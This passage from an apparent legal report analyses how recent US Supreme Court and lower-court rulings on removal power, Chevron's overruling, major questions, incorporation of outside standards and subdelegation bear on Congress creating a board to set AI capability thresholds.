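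Chief Justice John Roberts began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do that alone, and Roberts reasoned that the people who help must answer to the President, and that they do so only if the President can dismiss them. He found the same view in the 1789 debate over creating the first departments, in which the First Congress treated the power to dismiss department heads as the President's own. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a President dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

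Roberts then noted that the Commission writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues for penalties, all of which he considered executive work. In his view, an agency that uses authority from Congress to regulate private conduct is exercising executive power, even when its rules resemble legislation. A board that only set AI thresholds would therefore still come under the President's control.

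Since 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court has upheld broad grants of rule-making power on the theory that an official who follows an intelligible principle is carrying out the law. That reasoning makes it hard to argue that the official has no executive power when the President wants to dismiss him.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not say who may dismiss officers, and that the Court should leave the matter to Congress and the President, who had created agencies like the Commission for some 140 years. In her view, the House in 1789 decided only that the President could dismiss department heads, and did not consider whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot restrict a power that the Constitution gives to the President.

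James Madison's speeches in that debate support Roberts, but a vote about the departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury seems weak evidence about a commission of experts. Sotomayor's stronger argument was that the Court had unanimously upheld this same provision in *Humphrey's Executor* and Congress had relied on the ruling ever since. Roberts answered that the Court had been retreating from that ruling for decades, and that independence from the President tends to make an agency more dependent on Congress.

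The ruling also weakens rules on party balance. Congress can still reserve seats for the opposition, but a President can now dismiss whoever fills them. By the day of the decision, the Commission had only two members left. If Congress protected the members of an AI board from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the board in place, as the Supreme Court did with other bodies in 2010 and 2020. The President would then control a board that Congress had designed to be independent.

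### Who may still have protection

Roberts did not say that everyone in a federal post must be removable at will. Congress may still create independent bodies to assist it with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished suing to enforce the law from gathering information. A panel that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress could therefore probably keep its independence, but its findings would not be binding. Roberts also left open whether judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court must be removable at will.

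The Court did not settle how far its reasoning applies to inferior officers, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. The patent judges in *Arthrex* kept their protection from removal because a superior could review their decisions. Congress might likewise let the Secretary dismiss members of an AI board only for cause, if the Secretary could also reject any threshold they proposed. The members would have one layer of protection, not the two that the Court forbade in 2010, because the President can dismiss the Secretary at will.

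This is probably the most independence that a binding board can now have. Members would not lose their posts over an unwelcome vote, though their figure could still fail. The design is somewhat risky because Roberts also wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", and he made no exception there for inferior officers.

The one clear exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had named two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents before she joined the board. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the President had not given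 her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify dismissal.

Roberts also held that the governors' protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. He relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a bank's credit. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition.

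Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Federal Reserve regulates commercial banks as well as setting monetary policy, and Thomas objected that the early banks had no regulatory function. Roberts answered that a tradition need not be "trapped in amber" and may adapt to a modern economy. Barrett has a point, because defenders of the Federal Trade Commission could say much the same about a practice that began in the 1880s.

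An AI board is unlikely to benefit from this exception. The Congressional Research Service expects that the Court might look for founding-era precedents when it judges other bodies, and the early republic had nothing much like a regulator of AI models. Congress could not safely give the job to the Federal Reserve either, because Roberts declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

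### What remains of Kavanaugh's concern

Before *Slaughter*, an agency's independence could also count against delegating power to it. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh defended delegation by relying on the President's control of agencies, and he was more concerned about delegation to independent agencies.

*Slaughter* removes most of the basis for that concern. The President can now dismiss the heads of nearly all such agencies and is responsible for what they do. The Federal Reserve remains an exception, but Kavanaugh joined the majority in *Cook* and regards the Fed's independence as long settled. His reasoning now mostly helps a threshold body, provided that a presidential appointee can overrule it. It may also make him less likely to cast a fifth vote for Justice Neil Gorsuch's stricter nondelegation test.

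Gorsuch drew the opposite lesson in his own concurrence in *Slaughter*. He thought Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that the President would control them. The President can now combine their powers against a single target, so a company that survives an investigation by one agency may then face a new rule from another. Congress cannot easily take the powers back, because the President can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch therefore wanted the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine in earnest. No other justice joined him, though Paul, Weiss thought his opinion could prompt new challenges.

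The point about vetoes is strong for statutes that Congress passed while *Humphrey's Executor* was good law. It is weaker for a future AI law, because Congress would know who will control the board when it writes the law. Congress could also make the board's power expire after a few years, so that a President who wanted to keep it would need Congress to renew it.

### Whether private directors are officers

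Congress may not be able to avoid presidential control by giving the work to a private organisation. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the law professor Alexander Volokh have argued that the directors of private rule-making bodies can be officers too, because the Appointments Clause depends on the power a person holds.

*Braidwood* gives some support to the argument that directors of the private horseracing authority are officers. The Task Force members were unpaid volunteers with careers elsewhere, and both sides accepted that they became officers once Congress made their grades binding. If the directors are officers too, they hold office unlawfully, because no President, court or department head chose them. Better supervision by the FTC would not make their appointments lawful.

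The Fifth Circuit concluded that the authority is private under *Lebron* and therefore outside the Appointments Clause. This reasoning is uncomfortably circular, since the authority counts as private partly because the government does not appoint its board. Congress can therefore avoid the Clause's requirements by leaving appointments to private parties. Judge Duncan relied on the private nondelegation doctrine to guard against this.

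A subordinate private body needs an agency that can reject its decisions, and an inferior officer needs a superior with the same power, so in practice the two sides differ mainly over who chooses the directors. The history in *Cook* slightly favours Duncan, since private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors and Roberts treated the arrangement as a respectable tradition. But if Thomas is right that the early banks regulated nobody, their directors are a poor guide to how people who write binding rules for an industry should be chosen.

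Duncan's position also depends on a doctrine that Jackson doubts is an independent rule. If the Court abandoned that doctrine, the Appointments Clause would be an obvious replacement, and a private AI standards body with binding power might need a Secretary to appoint its directors. Congress could require such appointments now as a precaution, but under *Lebron* that might make the organisation a public body.

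## How courts review an expert agency after Loper Bright

A board that sets AI thresholds could have a valid grant of power and properly appointed members and still lose in court if a developer persuades the judges that the board misread its statute. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But Congress can still let an agency choose a number, and judges still give agencies considerable deference on scientific questions.

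### Chevron's two steps

The old rule came from *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Congress had told states to require permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of air pollution, without saying whether a source was a whole factory or each polluting machine inside it. EPA chose the whole factory, so a company could install a dirtier boiler without a permit if it offset the added emissions elsewhere on the site.

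The Supreme Court upheld EPA's choice using a two-step method that lawyers called Chevron deference. A judge first used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to determine whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency had to obey. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if another seemed better.

*Chevron* deference let an agency replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, for example under a new administration. In 2005 the Court held that an agency could also depart from a court's earlier reading, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. Over time the Court narrowed the rule, mainly to readings that an agency had adopted through formal procedures such as notice and comment, and to statutes that the agency administered. The justices last deferred to an agency under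 *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts continued to do so.

### The herring boats

The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about herring fishing. Congress lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing the fishery. Under a 2020 rule, the agency aimed to put observers on half the trips of certain boats in the Atlantic herring fishery. If the government did not supply an observer, the boat's owner had to hire one, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%.

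Congress had expressly made three other groups of vessels pay for observers, and for two of them it had capped the fees at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. It had not said who should pay in the herring fishery. Several family businesses argued that the agency therefore could not charge them. The D.C. Circuit found the statute not wholly clear and deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep *Chevron*. It overruled *Chevron* six to three and never decided who should pay the observers.

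Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, in which Congress told reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section sets lenient standards for reviewing policy choices and findings of fact. Courts may set aside an agency's policy choice if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and its findings of fact in a formal proceeding if substantial evidence does not support them. Roberts reasoned that Congress would have written a lenient standard for questions of law too if it had wanted one.

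Roberts also rejected the usual defence of *Chevron*, which was that Congress means the agency to resolve any ambiguity it leaves in a statute. He reasoned that many ambiguities are accidental, and that judges regularly resolve them in cases that involve no agency by settling on the best reading they can find. He wrote that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible". He thought judges could get the expertise they needed from the parties, including the agency.

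Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave examples of questions judges would now have to decide. One is when a chain of amino acids is long or specific enough to be a "protein," which Congress regulates as a biological product. Another is whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State are "distinct" from other populations under the law that protects endangered animals. A third is how many flights to allow under Congress's order for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. Kagan thought Congress, if asked, would give such questions to scientists and to officials who answer to the President.

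Kagan pointed out that the 1946 Act states no standard of review for questions of law, although the same section expressly tells courts to consider some matters afresh. She argued that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. She also cited decisions from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred to agencies, including one on whether newspaper sellers were "employees". Congress, she added, had known about *Chevron* for 40 years without abolishing it, and she could think of only two statutes in which it had opted out.

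The two sides' arguments about the text seem about equally strong. Roberts was right that an ambiguity is not the same as a grant of power, and Kagan conceded that *Chevron* rested on a presumption. But her examples count against the view that every statute has one best meaning. It is hard to believe that Congress fixed how much two groups of squirrels must differ genetically by writing "distinct". The majority answers that the best reading of such a word sometimes leaves the choice to the agency. How much *Loper Bright* changes therefore depends on how often judges read statutes that way.

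*Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond 2024) separates several things that judges call expertise. An agency may know what a statute means because it helped put the statute into effect from the start, have experience in making policy, or understand the science. Roberts's answer works well for the first of these, since an agency can tell the court what it knows. It works least well for policy, because a judge cannot determine from evidence how much quiet is worth giving up for how many sightseeing flights.

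### What Congress can still leave to an agency

Roberts accepted that Congress often gives agencies discretion, and he described three ways it can do so. Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, as it did when it required nuclear operators to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. It can also empower an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The constitutional requirement of an intelligible principle still applies to these grants.

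When a judge finds a grant of this kind, the judge determines its boundaries and then checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its choice. Agencies can fail this review even when the statutory language is loose. Congress had told EPA to regulate certain power plant emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the agency lost because it had refused to consider cost when it made that finding.

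An agency without such a grant can still try to persuade the court. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Court said that an agency's view of the law deserves weight, now called Skidmore respect, according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. A judge may find the agency's view helpful and still reject it, whereas *Chevron* required judges to accept a reasonable reading. A board that had read "dangerous" the same way since its first year, and had published tests to explain why, would have a much stronger case than one that changed its reading after each election.

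*Loper Bright* did not change the lenient standards for reviewing facts and policy, which matter most to a body that works with test results. The leading older case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. This was uncertain because no permanent store existed. The Court found that the Commission had not acted arbitrarily, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

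The Court took a similar approach a year after *Loper Bright*, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. Federal law required the Surface Transportation Board to study the railway's environmental effects before approving it. The appeals court thought the Board should also have studied the effects of oil projects at either end. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), all eight justices who took part ruled for the Board. Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* quotes the Court's instruction that judges should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about what to study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

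The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests that *Seven County* and *Loper Bright* are compatible, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies taking the lead on technical judgments. This distinction is useful, but the environmental law in *Seven County* requires an agency to study effects without dictating what it then decides. Judges may review a numerical limit more closely if it stops a company from selling its product.

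The boundary between law and technical judgment can also be hard to find. Whether a particular AI model has a "dangerous capability" depends partly on the model and partly on what "dangerous" means. The 1944 case about newspaper sellers raised the same difficulty. Roberts read that decision as applying a term to particular facts, and he noted that the Court had deferred inconsistently even then. Kagan replied that a term's meaning develops as it is applied to one case after another. *Loper Bright* did not really settle how judges should treat such mixed questions, and AI thresholds will produce many of them.

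### What the lower courts have done

Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in the six months after it was decided. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) covers every decision from that period that cited it in the Supreme Court (10), the federal appeals courts (111) and state courts (28). It also includes 121 federal trial court decisions that a legal database classified as discussing the ruling seriously, but leaves out roughly 150 that mostly mentioned it in passing.

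When somebody directly challenged a new rule, agencies won six court decisions and lost 31, a loss rate of almost 84%. They did much better with orders, which are decisions about particular parties, such as permits and penalties. Courts upheld 54 and wholly or partly rejected 22, a success rate of 71%. Across all the civil cases, the government won 62.8%.

Most of the 31 losses should not be attributed to *Loper Bright*. In 16 of them, the court had only halted the rule while the case continued. At least six of those 16 concerned rules on gender identity, which opponents had challenged in separate courts in six states, so a few unpopular rules account for a good part of the total. Craig thinks courts would probably have overturned many of these rules under the old law too.

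The difference between rules and orders is still worth attention because an agency's first AI threshold would be a new rule. Craig's explanation is that orders are usually part of an agency's everyday work, whereas a new rule is more likely to take a statute in a new direction. Judges treated the dispute as a question about the limits of the agency's authority in 18 decisions on new rules but only five on orders.

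Judges can also reach opposite conclusions about the same rule. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. In July a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted the Commission's reading of its powers, but in August a federal judge in Texas held that the Commission had no authority to issue the ban and had acted arbitrarily.

A later count better shows which arguments work. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation. They counted a case as an agency win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason.

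| How the court resolved the legal question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* had already settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute was ambiguous, and its best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The statute was ambiguous, and the court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

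The first row reflects the Court's promise in *Loper Bright* that rulings made under *Chevron* would stand. The next two rows differ sharply, though 18 cases is a small sample. A judge who already agrees with an agency may also find it convenient to say that Congress gave the agency discretion, in which case that finding did not cause the win. Even so, an agency would clearly prefer to defend a statute that expressly delegates authority.

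*Skidmore* respect seems to have made little difference to outcomes. Courts considered it in 15 of the 49 cases where they chose the best reading themselves, and agencies won eight of those 15, about the same share as in the other 34. Goodwin and Holm also found that a few judges used the *Skidmore* factors against an agency, for instance because it had departed from its own past practice.

### How much has changed

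Agencies won 77.4% of cases under *Chevron* and 56% under *Skidmore*, according to a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker that Goodwin and Holm cite. Their new overall win rate of 57% is almost the same as the *Skidmore* rate. But agencies and their opponents may now be litigating over different rules, so the fall from 77% to 57% is only a rough measure of *Loper Bright*'s effect.

Justice Department lawyers have played down the change. According to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, the department's Lindsay Clayton told a panel that agencies' success rates had stayed fairly consistent. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reported that a department attorney said appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department defends agencies in court, so its lawyers have a reason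 to sound confident.

Some supporters of the ruling agree that it caused no upheaval. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *John Chisholm Recounts Loper Bright After Two Years* (2026) puts the agencies' success rate at roughly 75% under *Chevron* and near 60% since, and calls the change "evolutionary, not revolutionary". The same advocacy group's reply to Goodwin and Holm, *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), treats the lower rate as a sign that the ruling is having its intended effect. By the group's own figures, agencies still win most cases, but the drop is large enough to matter to a company deciding whether to sue.

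Success rates also cannot account for disputes that never reach a court. An agency that expects to lose may write a weaker rule or none at all.

Kagan's larger complaint was that judges would now make scientific and policy decisions without the training or mandate to do so. She named the rules for AI development as one area where courts would play "a commanding role". AI regulation is probably especially exposed because the technology changes quickly, while Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. An agency can apply an old word to a new AI model, but it can no longer expect deference if it gives the word a new meaning. Craig warns that if courts keep favouring the old over the new, agencies may almost lose the ability to use old statutes for new problems.

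Courts can also strike down a rule based on a recent statute. In 2021 Congress told the FCC to prevent discrimination in access to broadband. The Eighth Circuit later struck down the resulting rule because it exceeded the agency's authority, according to Unwritten Law's *How Loper Bright Is Changing the Courts* (2026), a podcast by lawyers who welcome *Loper Bright*.

But Kagan's warning is too gloomy about a law that Congress has yet to write. Legislators who passed statutes before 2024 expected agencies to resolve the ambiguities, and the Court changed the rule afterwards. Legislators writing an AI law know the new rule and can draft for it, though they may not be able to agree on clear wording. Where they cannot, a court may now decide a point that an expert agency would have settled under *Chevron*.

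### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. This is harder to meet than the ordinary test, which an agency passes if its reading of the statute is the best. A merely plausible reading is not enough in a major case, and judges are reluctant to find an enormous power in a vague phrase.

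The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had let EPA limit pollution from existing power plants, based on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that make a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given EPA the power to decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. The majority stressed that EPA had found this power in a little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programmes. Kagan, in dissent, answered that Congress had used broad words so that EPA could deal with unforeseen problems.

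The U.S. Supreme Court considered how the doctrine applies to the President in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President respond to certain foreign threats with measures that include regulating "importation". In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and for a time the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. No earlier President had used the Act to impose a tariff. On 20 February 2026, six justices held that it does not authorise tariffs.

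The six agreed on the result but not on the doctrine:

- Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. They thought Congress would not have handed over its power to tax in such vague language, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs.
- Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that ordinary interpretation was enough. Congress had listed nine things the President could do, and none of them was taxing.
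- Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented.

The passage on major questions therefore has only three votes and is not binding. The doctrine itself is not in danger, because *West Virginia* remains good law and all three dissenters had joined the majority in that case. It is uncertain how far the doctrine applies to emergencies and foreign affairs, which could matter a great deal if a President used emergency powers to stop the release or export of an AI model.

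Justices who accept the doctrine also explain it differently. Gorsuch has described it as protecting the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. Barrett has described it as common sense about how people give instructions, since a reasonable listener does not expect a casual phrase to grant a huge power. On her account, a judge may find the authorisation in context, including the statute's purpose and history. Gorsuch would probably require more explicit words.

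An AI threshold is most vulnerable to legal challenge when an agency bases it on a statute that Congress wrote for something else. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A duty to report is fairly modest, but if an agency had used the same Act to require a licence for those runs, a challenger could have pointed to the novelty of the claimed power, its economic importance and the fact that the Act doesn't mention AI.

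A new law that expressly authorized an agency to set the threshold would largely answer this objection. But if Congress had written the law for a handful of frontier developers and the agency lowered the threshold until it covered most software companies, judges might well ask for clearer authority. Congress could prevent that argument by stating how low the threshold may go.

### Three ways to write an AI threshold clause

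Suppose Congress requires a licence to release any AI model with a "dangerous capability". The agency runs trials in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. It then issues a rule that a model has a dangerous capability if it at least doubles the share of novices who succeed. One developer's model raises that share from 10% to 22%. The developer sues, arguing that a capability is not dangerous if 78% of novices still fail.

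How the court handles the case depends heavily on the wording of the statute:

| Wording | What the court decides afresh | What it leaves to the agency, within reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a dangerous capability" | What the phrase means, and so probably whether doubling is the right test | The trial's design and its results |
| "a dangerous capability, as defined by the agency by regulation" | Whether the definition stays within the outer limits of the phrase | The definition, including the choice of doubling, and the trials |
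| "a test score or level of training compute that the agency sets", after considering listed factors | What each factor means, and whether the agency considered it | The number, how to weigh the factors, and the trials |

With the bare phrase, the agency could argue that "dangerous" is a flexible word like "appropriate", so Congress must have meant to leave it some discretion. A judge might agree, but the agency would be unwise to count on that. Goodwin and Holm found that some courts decided for themselves what phrases such as "crime of child abuse" meant, although the phrases could arguably have been read as giving the agency discretion. Adding a general power to make rules might not help either. One speaker on a panel reported by Thomson Reuters thought that such a power earns deference only if the grant also gives the agency some discretion.

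The bare phrase would also be hard to update. If the court held that a capability is dangerous only when most novices succeed, the agency would have to follow that reading until Congress changed the law, whereas under *Chevron* it could often have adopted a different one later. The agency could still run new trials and find that more models met the court's test.

Letting the agency define the phrase solves most of this problem, and the developer in the example would probably lose. The agency would have to explain why it chose doubling instead of, for example, a 50% success rate, but the court could not impose its own preference. The definition would still have to stay within the outer limits of the phrase. One that covered a model because it wrote offensive jokes would surely fail. One based only on training compute would be open to doubt, because compute measures what went into a model,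 and a court might hold that it is not a capability. An agency using a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need evidence that models above that level tend to have the dangerous ability, and even that might not satisfy a strict judge.

The third wording avoids the difficulty by naming compute directly. Congress could tell the agency to set the compute level it judges appropriate to protect the public from models that substantially help people build biological weapons. The statute might list factors for the agency to consider, such as trial results, improvements in algorithmic efficiency and the cost to developers. A court would then mostly ask whether the agency had considered those factors and whether the evidence reasonably supported the level it chose. As algorithms improved, the agency could lower that level without arguing about what any word in the statute means.

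A list of factors creates its own risks, because a judge interprets each one without deferring to the agency. If the agency counted the cost of testing but ignored the cost of delay, a developer could argue that "cost to developers" includes both. A long list also gives challengers more chances to find something the agency overlooked. Congress could limit these risks by requiring the agency to consider only two or three factors and letting it consider others it finds relevant.

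## Adopting standards written by outside or international bodies

Congress or an agency could also take an AI threshold from an outside document. A law might require a licence for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test published by a standards organisation. Static incorporation adopts a named edition of the test, while dynamic incorporation adopts whichever edition is current. Under dynamic incorporation, the organisation could exempt a model by making the test harder, without any decision by a public official. A model that scored 65% on the old edition might score 50% on the new one, and its developer would no longer need a licence.

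### The most recent edition

Pennsylvania automatically adopted new editions of a private medical guide for about twenty years, until the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). Under a 1996 statute, an employer could demand a medical examination of an injured worker who had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks. The doctor rated the worker's permanent impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA), a private professional body. Workers rated at 50% or more kept their total disability benefits. The rest moved to partial benefits, which ended after 500 weeks. The guide's fourth edition was current in 1996. The AMA made major revisions in 2001 and 2008, and each new edition became law in Pennsylvania as soon as it appeared.

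Mary Ann Protz injured her knee at work in 2007. A doctor rated her impairment at 10% under the sixth edition of the American Medical Association's impairment guides, and her employer asked to move her from total to partial disability benefits. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the statute requiring use of the guides violated the state constitution, which gives legislative power to the legislature. Justice David Wecht wrote that the AMA could adopt a formula under which nearly every worker, or almost none, reached the 50% threshold for total disability. The legislature had given the AMA no standards and had not required it to hold hearings, take comments or explain its method. Wecht had no reason to think the AMA had behaved badly, but he considered its behaviour irrelevant to whether the legislature could give it this power.

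The employer replied that using up-to-date medicine was itself a policy choice, and that the legislature had made it. Wecht thought this circular, because a legislature could defend any delegation by saying it had decided to delegate. But the employer's argument was stronger than that, because the legislature had decided what the ratings were for and where to draw the line, and New Mexico's highest court had upheld the same "most recent edition" wording in 1996. Wecht also doubted that the guide was only a collection of medical knowledge, and he seems right. Medicine can establish how well a damaged hand works, but not what percentage of a whole person it is worth. People who design an AI test make similar judgments when they choose which tasks count as dangerous and how to weigh them.

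Pennsylvania would also have had difficulty giving the AMA instructions. According to the guide, 44 states required or recommended its use, so the AMA was unlikely to rewrite it for one of them, and Wecht suggested that the First Amendment might prevent the state from trying. A state that adopted an international AI test would have the same problem.

The court said that a legislature may adopt an existing text as its own. But it refused to read "most recent edition" as meaning the fourth edition, and it struck down the whole section. In 2018 the legislature replaced it with a section that named the second printing of the sixth edition. Because the legislature knew which edition would apply, it could also choose a threshold to suit that edition, and it lowered the threshold for keeping total disability benefits from 50% to 35%.

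Sherri Connelly, who injured her wrist in 1994 and received a 5% rating in 2023, challenged the new law partly because a fixed edition may become obsolete. Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court, an intermediate appeals court, ruled against her on 31 August 2026. Judge McCullough (2026), in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, followed earlier rulings that the legislature makes its own policy decision when it adopts an existing text. Pennsylvania may therefore use an outdated standard, but it may not adopt updates automatically without guiding whoever writes them. This limit is tolerable for a medical guide with years between editions, but it would be a more serious problem for AI tests, which can become too easy much faster.

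### Federal agencies and fixed editions

Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires federal agencies to use static incorporation. A rule incorporates only the approved edition of a publication, and "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The Director of the Federal Register, the official journal in which agencies publish their rules, must approve each incorporation. The agency must also state the publication's title, date and edition and tell readers where they can examine and obtain a copy, according to the eCFR, the government's online version of the code. To adopt a newer edition, an agency must amend its own rule, normally after notice and comment, so a public official makes the decision and a court can review it.

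At the same time, federal policy encourages agencies to use outside standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Under White House budget office guidance, such a body should be open and balanced, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. An agency that needed a test for AI models would have good reason to look for an existing one before designing its own, but it would still have to adopt a particular edition and defend that choice.

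Part 51 governs only agency regulations, so it does not stop Congress from writing "the most recent edition" into a statute. A challenger to such a statute would argue that the standards body was not subordinate, because no agency could reject the new edition. Congress could answer that the body writes its standards for its own purposes and exercises no government power. The *Protz* court did not accept that kind of answer, but a federal court might if many industries already used the standard.

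### When an agency hands on its own decision

Subdelegation occurs when an agency lets an outsider make a decision that Congress gave to the agency. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of a network an established telephone company must lease to new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether going without a part would "impair" the competitors' service. It found that competitors generally needed access to the switches that served households and small businesses, but conditions varied by market. It therefore let state utility commissions make exceptions and gave them almost unlimited discretion over what counted as a market. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to give one.

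Judge Stephen Williams held that the FCC could not do this. Courts presume that an agency may delegate a decision to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but the agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it to delegate one to an outsider. Williams reasoned that the public cannot easily tell whom to blame for an outsider's decision, and that outsiders may pursue aims of their own. He applied the rule to the state commissions even though they were public bodies. Matthew Stephenson, who was a clerk at the time, recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023) that the earlier cases had seemed "a confusing mess", and credits Williams with putting them in order.

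The FCC had asked for *Chevron* deference because the statute did not forbid subdelegation. Williams refused, since a statute is not ambiguous every time Congress fails to prohibit something. The ruling therefore does not depend on *Chevron* and should remain good law now that *Chevron* has been overruled.

Williams accepted that outsiders may contribute to an agency's decision in three ways:

- **Conditions.** An agency with broad power to grant permits may require another body's approval first, if that approval is reasonably connected to its own decision. For example, officials at a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town.
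- **Facts.** An agency may use outsiders to gather information. One agency lawfully hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres because it kept the final decision on certifying them.
- **Advice.** An agency may ask for policy recommendations if it makes the final decision itself and does not merely "rubber-stamp" what it receives.

In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Elena Kagan applied the constitutional rule on private bodies, and the FCC's power to refuse was enough to satisfy it. The warning about rubber-stamping appears to conflict with that decision, but Williams was asking what Congress had authorised the agency to do. An agency could comply with the constitutional rule and still exceed the authority Congress gave it.

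If Congress told an agency to determine which AI models are dangerous, the agency could pay a private laboratory to test them, but it could not let the laboratory decide what "dangerous" meant. The agency might also be able to accept a pass on the laboratory's test in place of a pass on its own. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit similarly allowed a federal board that licensed actuaries to accept a recognised private society's examination in place of its own. Congress can avoid most of these disputes by stating in the statute what outsiders may do, as the FRONTIER Act would for private verifiers, but the constitutional limits on private power would still apply.

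### Decisions of treaty parties

Countries could also agree by treaty to let an international body set an AI threshold. American courts would probably not enforce that threshold unless Congress or an agency adopted it. The main authority is Judge Randolph's 2006 opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

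The United States belongs to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act. The treaty required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" the amount needed for critical uses. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes of this could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said countries should take account of available stocks and take all feasible steps to reduce their use of the chemical.

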